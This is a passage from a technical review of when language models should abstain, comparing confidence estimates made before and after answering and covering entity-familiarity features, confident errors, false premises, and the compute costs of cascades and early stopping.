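Task length alone doesn't predict how much a judge gains from seeing the answer. Kale argues that a judge should learn more from reading a long solution than a one-word answer because the solution contains more evidence, and the large gain for Claude in mathematics supports this. But among the probes, mathematics had the smallest gain of the three domains, and the coding tasks, which are by far the longest, had no gain. Mistakes are also harder to find in long work. None of these studies varied length while keeping everything else the same.

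The quality of the judge matters more, because a written answer helps only to the extent that the judge can check it. Xiao and colleagues' results for Llama-3-70B come close to a controlled test, because two judges assessed the same answers to the same questions. With only the question, Llama and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success almost equally well, scoring 0.747 and 0.753. Reading the answer raised Llama's score by 0.041 and Qwen's by 0.122. Qwen answers 83.5% of this exam correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama, so it more often detects wrong answers.

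This may also explain the coding results. Running a proposed change to a program is an excellent way to check it, but Kaddour and colleagues allowed the reviewers only to read the code, so they couldn't see the test results. Judging whether 107 changed lines behave correctly just by reading them may be about as hard as writing them. The result therefore applies to reviewers that can't run the code, and a reviewer with working tests might do much better.

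Some judges also make little use of the particular answer they are rating. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, had models rate their confidence before solving a problem and after each attempt. The ratings after different attempts at the same problem were often close and didn't reliably identify the best attempt. The ratings did differ between problems, but a pre-answer estimate can capture those differences too. For one model, the post-answer rating had an AUROC of 0.745 on 100 problems, and adding the pre-answer rating raised this only to 0.757.

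A third possible explanation is that models are biased towards their own work, and the paired results from Xiao and colleagues fit this. All four judges gained more from reading the other model's responses than from reading their own. Llama-3-70B, for example, gained 0.052 on Qwen's responses and 0.041 on its own. Qwen was the more accurate model, so lower accuracy can't explain why Llama-3-70B gained more on Qwen's responses. The differences for the two Llama models are small, though, and Xiao and colleagues give no error margins for them.

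Kaddour and colleagues looked for self-preference on 25 tasks. GPT's estimates of success averaged 74% for its own changes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. They describe the first result as self-preference and the second as the reverse. A simpler reading is that both models rated GPT's changes higher, and GPT did succeed more often over the full set of tasks. The reviewers were overconfident about the other model's work as well as their own, so self-preference can't be the main reason for their high estimates.

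The choice of metric explains some of the disagreement. Finlay and colleagues trained otherwise similar models, some to state their confidence only before reasoning and others only after answering, with the success rate as the target in both cases. They tested the models on TriviaQA and on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

| Model and test | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
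|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.508 | 0.787 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.606 | 0.840 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.495 | 0.868 |

Pre-answer and post-answer confidence have about the same calibration error, with pre-answer confidence slightly better on mathematics, but post-answer confidence has a much higher AUROC. The larger model had learned to state nearly the same confidence before every mathematics problem, close to its average success rate. Such confidence is well calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain.

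Kale's probes show that questions alone can support a better ranking than 0.508 on both trivia and mathematics. When Finlay and colleagues trained models to state confidence at both points, the estimates made before reasoning tended to collapse to a few values unless they were trained first. The reward for that estimate varies little between attempts at the same problem, so other rewards outweigh it. The same weak training signal could explain the result here.

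When the same model estimated its confidence before and after answering, the second estimate reflected the answer. On test questions unlike its training data, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points after a correct answer and fell by an average of 3.6 points after an incorrect one. These changes are modest but in the right direction, which was not true of the standard code reviewers.

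The choice of metric can't explain why Kale's results differ from those of Kaddour and colleagues, however, because both studies used AUROC to compare probabilities that models stated in words. The studies differ in their tasks and in what the judge could check.

### What the gains would mean for coverage

None of these teams reports coverage for both triggers at the same level of risk, so the effect on a system that abstains has to be estimated. Kale, Finlay and colleagues, and Kaddour and colleagues measure ranking and calibration but not coverage. Xiao and colleagues report coverage only for judges that are given the answer.

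Suppose a model answers 70% of its questions correctly, and the confidence scores of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines the distance between the curves, and therefore the whole risk-coverage curve. Kale's probes for factual recall had AUROCs of 0.696 before the answer and 0.756 after it. At 50% coverage, these would give selective accuracies of about 82% and 85%, a difference few users would notice. But if the operator requires 90% of the released answers to be right, coverage would be about 12% with the pre-answer probe and 29% with the post-answer probe.

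A gain of 0.06 in AUROC can therefore more than double the coverage of a strict system while barely affecting a lenient one. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and strict systems depend on the few highest-scoring cases, which have little influence on AUROC.

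## How confident false answers and false premises get past each trigger

A few false answers with very high confidence scores can force the operator of a strict system to raise the threshold, so that the system answers far fewer questions. Either trigger can miss these errors. Pre-answer confidence can be high for a question about a famous person even though the model never learned the fact, and post-answer confidence can be high for a false answer because the model gives it every time.

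### When a familiar name passes for knowledge

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for internal signals that a name is familiar. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

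Some features responded almost only to one group. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features responded this way for all four kinds of entity.

These features affect whether the model abstains. Artificially raising the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller model made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. Both effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B.

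Ferrando and colleagues read the features at the last token of the name. A language model processes text from left to right, so in a prompt such as "The film 12 Angry Men was directed by", a feature at the end of the title has the same value no matter which words follow. The feature may show that the model has learned something about the film, but not that it has learned who directed it.

In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how this can produce a false answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their evidence suggests that the model declines by default, because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active for any user's question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses them, and the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When a user asks the same about Michael Jordan, features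 for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

The same suppression can happen when the model lacks the fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of the known-answer features was active, and the model declined without any intervention.

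Lindsey and colleagues caution that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The Karpathy error is also only one case, so it doesn't show how often familiarity causes false answers. Not all models decline by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested models on people's names and found one group that often declined and another that always wrote a confident-looking biography.

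Later work supports the distinction between knowing a name and knowing a fact. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied a family of Polish models. In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, a linear probe separated famous entities from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.99, yet the model often made up details about the famous ones. Larger versions, with up to 11 billion parameters, did this much less. In another example, from the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

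A familiarity signal can also make a model abstain too often. The signals in the Bielik study only partly separated invented entities from real but obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system using such a signal will abstain more often when people ask about little-known entities.

Asking a model whether it recognises a name is no safer. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names.

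Fame alone doesn't explain these errors, however. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with a right and a wrong candidate scientist. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply favoured famous names. One GPT model's error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a link between a scientist and an institution or award. The Karpathy answer fits this explanation too, since both the researcher and the paper have strong links to deep learning.

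A pre-answer estimate can also use more than the name. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, active at the end of the question, that predicted whether the answer would be right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. They measured this on questions that a small Gemma chat model had attempted, so the feature gave some warning of errors that the model had not avoided by abstaining.

### False answers that come with high certainty

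Writing the answer down should expose some of these errors, but not if the model assigns the false answer a high probability. To find such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, started with questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another collection of factual questions. They then put a short preamble before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong.

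One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Chat training made this worse. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral-7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the chat version had a probability of at least 0.9.

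These percentages are shares of errors, and errors were uncommon. With the child's preamble on TriviaQA, the base Mistral model gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones. If 20% of the wrong answers were high-certainty, they would number about 138, or 0.7% of the questions. That rate would matter little in a system that can tolerate many errors, but it would matter in one with a 1% limit.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Among the six examples in the paper, "species richness" is marked wrong as the measure of the number of species in an area, although it is the standard term in ecology. Molly Parker is marked wrong as the mother in *Lost in Space*, although she played the role in the 2018 series. Other examples are clear mistakes, such as naming J. K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99. Simhi and colleagues removed many doubtful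 cases with automatic rules, but rules that compare an answer's wording with the answer key can't detect a second correct answer.

The confident errors recurred across preambles more often than chance would predict. For the chat version of Mistral on TriviaQA, the sets of high-probability errors under two different preambles overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *HACK* with 56 prompts designed to resemble ordinary use and found that 9% to 43% of the errors were made with certainty.

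They also tested ways to catch confident errors. Filters based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on these. Probes on the model's activations held up better, and adding extra examples of confident errors to a probe's training data helped a little more. Different models also tended to fail on different questions. Among questions that two models could both answer, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. This is a reason to use a second model as the judge, at least for facts it has learned.

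Both studies leave out questions that a model gets wrong however they are worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats these as a separate type of error. They are harder to detect with any method that relies on repeated answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each question ten times. About 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten answers, so semantic entropy can't flag them.

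*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with an average probability of at least 0.95. Among these, agreement across ten samples was little better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. This is partly because a model will repeat such high-probability answers in most samples whether or not they're true. The entropy of the model's final-layer token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so small differences in how the model spreads the remaining probability are still of some help in detecting wrong answers.

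### Whether both triggers miss the same errors

Familiarity errors and repeated errors appear to overlap, which would make each trigger less likely to catch what the other misses. The best evidence is in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, where Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They then divided the wrong answers by how strongly each depended on the person's name.

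To measure how much an error depended on the name, they blocked the model's attention from the end of the prompt to the name and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. In their example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago has learned a real link between Obama and the city, but uses it to answer the wrong question. An unassociated hallucination depends less on the name and is closer to a generic guess.

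The table shows how well each signal separates each kind of error from correct answers by Llama-3-8B, measured by AUROC. The first three signals are available before the model answers, while the last two need at least one answer.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
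| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All five signals detect unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

This is partly because of how Cheang and colleagues grouped the errors. Blocking the name will tend to change the next-token probabilities most when one answer was much more likely than the others, so the method probably selects errors to which the model gave a high probability. That would push the AUROC for answer probability towards chance. They acknowledge that their grouping guarantees some similarity in attention, but point out that separate interventions on the activations showed the same pattern. They did not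 test P(True) or confidence stated in words.

Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's wrong answers, but they limit how much filtering can improve accuracy. Llama answered 3,506 prompts (29%) correctly. A filter that removed all 7,381 unassociated errors and nothing else would leave the 1,406 associated errors, so selective accuracy would rise only to 71%. Associated errors also made up a larger share of the wrong answers about famous people, at 29% for the people with the most page views and 1% for those with the fewest.

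None of these teams counted the questions that got past both triggers, and that count determines how much a system gains by using both. Suppose each trigger accepts 30 of 100 false answers. In each cell of the table below, the first number applies if the two triggers' mistakes are unrelated, and the second applies if they mostly coincide.

| | Post-answer trigger rejects | Post-answer trigger accepts |
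|---|---|---|
| **Pre-answer trigger rejects** | 49 / 65 | 21 / 5 |
| **Pre-answer trigger accepts** | 21 / 5 | 9 / 25 |

A system that requires both triggers to accept would release 9 false answers in one case and 25 in the other, compared with 30 for either trigger alone. It would also lose some right answers. Suppose each trigger independently accepts 80 of 100 right answers, so 64 pass both. With one trigger, the system releases 80 right and 30 false answers, for a selective accuracy of 73%. With both, accuracy rises to 88% if only 9 false answers get through. If 25 do, the second trigger reduces coverage without improving accuracy, which falls to 72%.

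The two triggers can miss the same errors even if neither influences the other, because some errors are hard for both to catch. With Llama's mix of errors, 1,000 wrong answers would include 160 associated errors and 840 unassociated ones. Suppose each trigger catches 35% of the associated errors and 85% of the unassociated ones, independently within each group. Each trigger alone would miss 230 errors. If their misses were independent across the whole set, 53 errors would get past both, but about 87 do. Of these, 68 are associated errors, so associated errors rise from 16% of all the errors to 78% of those that get past both triggers.

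### Questions that have no correct answer

The triggers' mistakes overlap much less on questions that nobody could answer correctly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) divides questions into three groups: answerable ones that the model gets right, answerable ones that it gets wrong, and unanswerable ones. The question about Adam Kalai's dissertation belongs to the second group for the models that invented a title.

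Wagner tested five chat models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. For each question, Wagner recorded the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the entropy of its first token, and the activations at the end of the prompt. Wagner then used logistic regressions to predict whether the answer was correct and whether the question was answerable, from either the two answer measurements or the activations. The averages below are for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where zero is the average over all the calibration questions.

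| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from activations | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Answer confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it is about as high for unanswerable questions as for wrong answers. The answerability score separates unanswerable questions from the rest, but barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. To check that the training hadn't caused this, Wagner retrained the score without any wrongly answered questions. It still grouped those questions with the correctly answered ones.

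Activations also carry some information about correctness. They predicted it with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.88, compared with 0.64 to 0.84 for answer confidence, and did better for the three larger models. The difference was much larger for answerability, which activations predicted with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 and answer confidence with only 0.54 to 0.67.

Much of that success may come from the wording of the questions. SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from its answerable ones in subject and vocabulary, and a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a benchmark of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise, as "Why do we use only 10% of our brains?" does. The questions with and without false premises come from the same forum and period. The table gives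 the range of AUROCs across the five models for detecting unanswerable questions in SelfAware and false premises in CREPE.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, trained | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK), by prompt | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Activations, trained | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Here P(IK) comes from a yes-or-no prompt instead of a trained output. On CREPE, it and P(True) did little better than guessing. The models were about as confident when answering questions with false premises as when answering sound ones. Probes trained on activations beat the other signals, though they scored far below their SelfAware results. A simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question, did slightly better than the probes, at 0.74 to 0.78. The probes trained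 on SelfAware also reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so they had learned something beyond SelfAware's vocabulary.

Answer confidence can reveal an unanswerable question if the question contains an unfamiliar name. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about made-up countries, answer confidence separated these questions from questions about real countries with an AUROC of 0.90. Answer confidence doesn't reveal a false premise about a familiar subject, because the model has plenty of related material to draw on, as it did for Karpathy's papers.

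### One threshold or two

The two scores detect different problems, so Wagner tested a policy that sets a separate threshold for each, as in the scheme from Wen and colleagues' survey, and answers only if both scores pass. A threshold on answer confidence alone has to be very high to exclude unanswerable questions, so it also rejects many right answers. A threshold on answerability alone accepts most answerable questions, including those the model gets wrong.

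The policy may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of SelfAware questions and checked the limits on a second, using an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. In the second set, Llama-3.1-8B released wrong answers to 3 of 18 questions, or 17%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 38%, which is still within the 50% limit.

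On a third set of questions, the two-threshold policy released 75% of Llama's right answers, compared with 31% for a threshold on answer confidence alone and 44% for one on answerability alone. A single score that a logistic regression learned from the two signals released 81%. All four methods met both limits. The gain therefore comes from using both signals and doesn't require two thresholds, but keeping the thresholds separate lets the operator see which kind of error each one controls.

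These percentages rest on only 16 right answers, of which the policies released 12, 5, 7 and 13. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure for Llama with 100 random divisions of the questions, the two-threshold policy met both limits in 68 of them and released 59% of the right answers on average. It also met both limits for Qwen2.5-14B, releasing 47% of the right answers. Wagner calls it the only policy to do so for that model, but the paper's results show that answerability alone also met them, releasing 35%. The two-threshold policy failed at least one limit for the other three models.

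SelfAware is also the easier test because its questions are easy to tell apart. On CREPE, Wagner's only limit was that the system could answer at most 15% of questions with false premises. Four of the five models met it, but they could then answer only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. An AUROC of about 0.7 is well above chance, yet a system that relies on it has to decline at least three-quarters of sound questions to avoid answering most questions with false premises.

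### Asking the model to check the premise

A model could also respond safely to a false premise by pointing out the mistake, rather than declining to answer. Wagner instructed Llama-3.1-8B to do this and tested it on 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. Without the instruction, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. With it, the model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one answer, it wrongly stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B failed to distinguish the two kinds of question, challenging 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones.

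Using the activations to decide when to give the instruction worked better. Wagner gave it only for the 35% of questions with the lowest answerability scores. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. When the same number of questions was chosen at random, the figures were 26% and 20%.

With equal numbers of sound and false premises, this raised the share of challenges that were justified from 56% to 75%, so the paper overstates the gain when it says that precision roughly tripled. In CREPE's natural mix, where about a quarter of the questions have a false premise, the same challenge rates would raise that share from 30% to 50%.

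A model can also be right to challenge a premise but give a false correction. Under the general instruction, an automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections confirmed that Llama correctly challenged 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen 61%. The true shares may be higher because the comparison misses some valid paraphrases. But some of the remaining corrections were new falsehoods, and the models stated them as confidently as the answers these corrections replaced.

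## What each trigger costs and how to combine them

An answer check usually catches more errors than a question check, but it uses more compute. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how long the answers are and how serious an error would be.

### Cost per question

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express the cost of handling a question in dollars:

C + λ_L · L + λ_E · [error] + λ_A · [abstention].

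C is the cost of computing, and L is the delay in seconds. The λs are the costs of each second of delay, each wrong answer released and each abstention. Each bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

For the computing bill, let q be the cost of checking a question, g the cost of generating an answer, j the cost of judging it and a the coverage. Both systems read the question, so that cost can be left out. The average bills are

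pre-answer: q + a · g
post-answer: g + j.

At matched coverage the two systems abstain equally often, so the price of abstention cancels. Ignoring delay for now, the answer check pays for itself if

λ_E · a · (A_post − A_pre) > (1 − a) · g + j − q,

where A is selective accuracy. The left side is the value of the errors avoided, and the right side is the extra computing cost. If reading the answer doesn't improve accuracy, the left side is zero and the extra cost buys nothing.

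Suppose output tokens cost $10 per million, input tokens cost $2 per million, and running a probe on the question costs almost nothing. The system answers half of its questions. As in the earlier estimate based on Kale's probes, judging those answers raises selective accuracy from 82% to 85%, which prevents 1.5 errors per 100 questions asked. The judge reads the question (50 tokens), the full answer and 30 tokens of instructions, then replies with one token.

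| Average per question | 20-token answer | 10,000-token reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Generating an answer | $0.00020 | $0.100 |
| Judging it | $0.00021 | $0.020 |
| Pre-answer system | $0.00010 | $0.050 |
| Post-answer system | $0.00041 | $0.120 |
| Extra cost of the post-answer system | $0.00031 | $0.070 |
| Break-even price of an error | $0.02 | $4.68 |

If we add the $0.0001 for reading the question, the post-answer system costs about 2.5 times as much in both cases, similar to the 2.2 to 2.5 times Kale reports. But the break-even price of an error is more than 200 times higher for the reasoning trace. If the judge is a probe on activations the model has already computed, j is close to zero and the break-even prices fall to $0.007 and $3.33.

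A system with a strict accuracy requirement gains coverage instead. In the earlier estimate, at 90% required accuracy, coverage was 12% with the pre-answer trigger and 29% with the post-answer trigger. With reasoning traces, the post-answer system would spend about 11 cents more per question to release 17 more answers per 100 questions, or about 64 cents per extra answer. With 20-token answers, each extra answer would cost about a fifth of a cent.

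These sums assume that declined questions would have used as many tokens as the others. According to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), wrong reasoning often keeps getting longer, while correct solutions tend to be short. If traces for the declined half would have been twice as long as the rest, with the same overall average, the question check would save 6,667 tokens per question instead of 5,000.

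Many errors cost far more than $4.68. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis at $333, by multiplying a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500. They also give a figure of $1,000. Both figures leave out harm that never leads to a lawsuit, so the real price is probably higher. At $333 per error, preventing 1.5 errors per 100 questions is worth about $5 per question, compared with 7 cents for the extra computing.

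### Costs that token counts miss

Delay can cost more than the tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a 10,000-token trace takes 100 seconds, so a user on the post-answer route may wait that long to read "I don't know". Zellinger and Thomson suggest a price of $1 a minute for medical note-taking, at which the wait costs $1.67. A question check that declines half of the questions saves an average of 83 cents in waiting time per question, which raises the break-even price of an error from $4.68 to about $60.

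Both triggers also need labelled examples to set a threshold. Kale's distilled predictors improved until they had about 300 to 400 examples. To label these, the operator has to generate answers and grade them, even for a pre-answer trigger, which is later used before any answer is written. Generating 300 traces costs about $30 at the prices above. Grading them costs $1,500 if a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each.

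After deployment, a question check leaves no record of what the model would have answered. In the hundred-question example, declining all 50 hard questions loses 20 right answers, and the operator can't tell which they were or notice if the number grows. To track the loss, the operator can have the model answer a small random sample of the declined questions and grade the results. An answer check at the same coverage withholds about 19 right answers, but they still exist as drafts.

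A person or a stronger model can check those drafts. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) suggests adding the time an expert spends checking and fixing a model's work to the cost of using it. Suppose an expert needs one minute to check a draft and five minutes to answer from scratch. About 37% of the 50 withheld drafts are right, so checking first takes an average of 1 + 0.63 × 5, or about 4.1 minutes. Checking first saves time whenever more than a fifth of the drafts are right. Only 8% of the hard answers that failed the check are right, so the expert would do better to ignore them.

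### A lenient question check, then an answer check

A system can use both triggers by declining the questions it seems least likely to answer correctly, answering the rest, and then judging those answers. If a share b of the questions passes the first check, the average compute per question is q + b(g + j), where q is the compute for the first check, g is the compute for generating an answer, and j is the compute for judging it.

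The first check should decline a question only if the system would withhold the answer even if it passed the second check. The imaginary second check from the hundred-question example passes 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. If the operator requires a 75% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1, the odds before writing must be at least 3/3.6, which is a 45% chance. Below that, the system would withhold even an answer that passed, so there is no point in writing it.

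The same reasoning gives an upper limit. A failed check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.10/0.75, or 0.13. If the success rate is above 96%, an answer that fails is still more than 75% likely to be right, so the system can release answers without checking them.

Computing costs raise the lower limit. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $3, which matches the 75% requirement. For a question with success rate s, writing an answer and releasing it only if it passes has an expected value of

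0.90 · s − 0.25 · (1 − s) · 3

dollars. This is zero at 45%, but it has to exceed 12 cents to pay for a reasoning trace and its judgement, which requires a success rate of 53%. For a 20-token answer, the limit stays at 45%.

This calculation assumes that the answer check works equally well on every question. It probably doesn't, because the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied tend to score well both before and after the answer. Releasing answers to the most promising questions without a check is therefore riskier than the 96% limit implies, and an operator may prefer to check those too.

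### Routing, cascading and silence

Operators with several models face a similar choice between deciding early and deciding late. Routing picks a model from the question alone. Cascading runs one model, judges its output and tries another if the output isn't good enough. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) derives the best strategy for each.

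The best router follows the rule that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, picking the model with the highest estimated quality minus λ times its cost. A cascade applies the rule again after each output, using updated estimates. Suppose a first model costs 1 unit and its output has an estimated quality of 0.3, while a second model would cost 2 units and has an estimated quality of 0.6. With λ at 0.1, stopping scores 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, and continuing scores 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.3, so the cascade continues. With λ at 1, it stops. (The example ignores uncertainty in the quality estimates. The full method uses the expected quality of the best output so far.)

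We can extend this theory to abstention by treating silence as a model that costs nothing and has a fixed quality u, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A system that decides from the question gets the larger of s and u, before computing costs. A system that writes first gets

E[max(r, u)],

the average over possible answers of the larger of r and u. This is never lower than max(s, u), and the difference is the most that waiting for the answer can be worth.

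With u at 0.75 and the imaginary check, an easy question is worth 0.90 if the system decides early. If it waits, 83.5% of answers pass the check, each with a 97.0% chance of being right, and the system abstains on the 16.5% that fail. Waiting is worth 0.835 × 0.970 + 0.165 × 0.75, or 0.934. On a hard question, waiting adds nothing, because even an answer that passes is only 71% likely to be right, which is below u.

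Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that cascading is worthwhile only if the estimate made after an output is much better than the one made before it. The same condition applies to abstaining after an output. Abstention is simpler in one respect: a cascade has to predict how well the next model will do on each question, but the value of abstaining is known in advance, so a fixed threshold on r is enough. However, rejecting a correct answer does more harm in abstention, because a cascade can still get a correct answer from the next model, while an abstaining system gives the user no answer.

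Their experiments show how much the results depend on the quality of the estimates. The table gives the area under the quality-cost curve, as a percentage. Cascade routing, their combined method, can choose any model at each step.

| Strategy | Software tasks (SWE-Bench) | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without looking at the question | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 |
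| Cascade with fixed thresholds | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Best cascade | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Cascade routing | 54.1 | 58.2 |

On the software tasks, the judge could run the benchmark's own tests to determine whether each solution worked. On the other tasks, the router had access to each question's source benchmark, so it could send mathematics questions to a mathematics model. Both conditions are unusually favourable. The code reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues studied, for example, had no tests to run. With more realistic estimates based on token probabilities, cascade routing gained at most 1.2 points.

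Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, tested cascades that can also decline. A small model answers first. If its confidence is high, the system releases the answer; if it is low, a larger model takes over; and if it is very low, the system abstains without running the larger model. The comparison systems could abstain only after the last model. Zellinger and colleagues set the thresholds on about 300 examples to minimise

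P(released error) + λ_c · E[cost] + λ_a · P(abstention).

Early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% across 16 model pairs and six benchmarks, while the share of abstentions rose by 4.1 percentage points. The combined loss fell by only 2.2%, and on TriviaQA it rose by 2.0%.

Most of the extra abstentions probably replaced right answers. The average error rate fell from 13.7% to 13.0%. If those rates are shares of all questions, as in the loss formula, then every 100 questions had 4.1 more abstentions, 0.7 fewer errors and 3.4 fewer right answers. This fits Zellinger and colleagues' finding that early abstention helps most when computing is expensive and the penalty for abstaining is small.

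### Stopping partway through an answer

A system can also decide whether to abstain while the model is writing. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct given the question and the first t tokens. This chance is the success rate s at t = 0 and r at the end of the answer. A small neural network computes the estimate from the model's activations at every token, and the system stops as soon as the estimate falls below the value of abstaining.

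Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule is at least as good as a question check. It is less certain to beat a single check later in the answer, because it may stop a model that would have recovered from a bad start.

The stopping rule gave much higher selective accuracy than the best question check on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Phi-3-mini solved 16% of the problems. When the system answered 10% of them, its selective accuracy was 34% with the question check and 64% with the stopping rule. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 43%, the figures were 69% and 91%. The stopping rule saved 92–95% as many tokens as a question check would when the system declined 90% of questions, and 63–86% as many when it declined 10%. Davidov and colleagues did not compare the rule with a judge that reads the finished answer, so the accuracy lost by stopping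 early is unknown.

Stopping generation early saves fewer tokens when answers are short. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, score each token by the size of the model's raw scores for the most likely next tokens, then average the few highest token scores. They stop generating once no new token has entered that top group for a set number of steps. This used 12–25% fewer tokens for two 4-billion-parameter models on three question-answering datasets. For Qwen3.5-4B on questions about news articles, AUROC was 0.750 with early stopping and 0.751 with the full answer.

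However, the model still has to finish every answer that the system releases. If the system declines half of its questions, a 25% saving on those questions reduces total generated tokens by about 13%. The news answers averaged 15.7 tokens, so stopping early saved about four tokens per declined question. Zhu and colleagues also trained a predictor, without correctness labels, to estimate the same score from the question alone. Its AUROC on the news questions was 0.717, so it could recover most of the ranking before the model wrote an answer.

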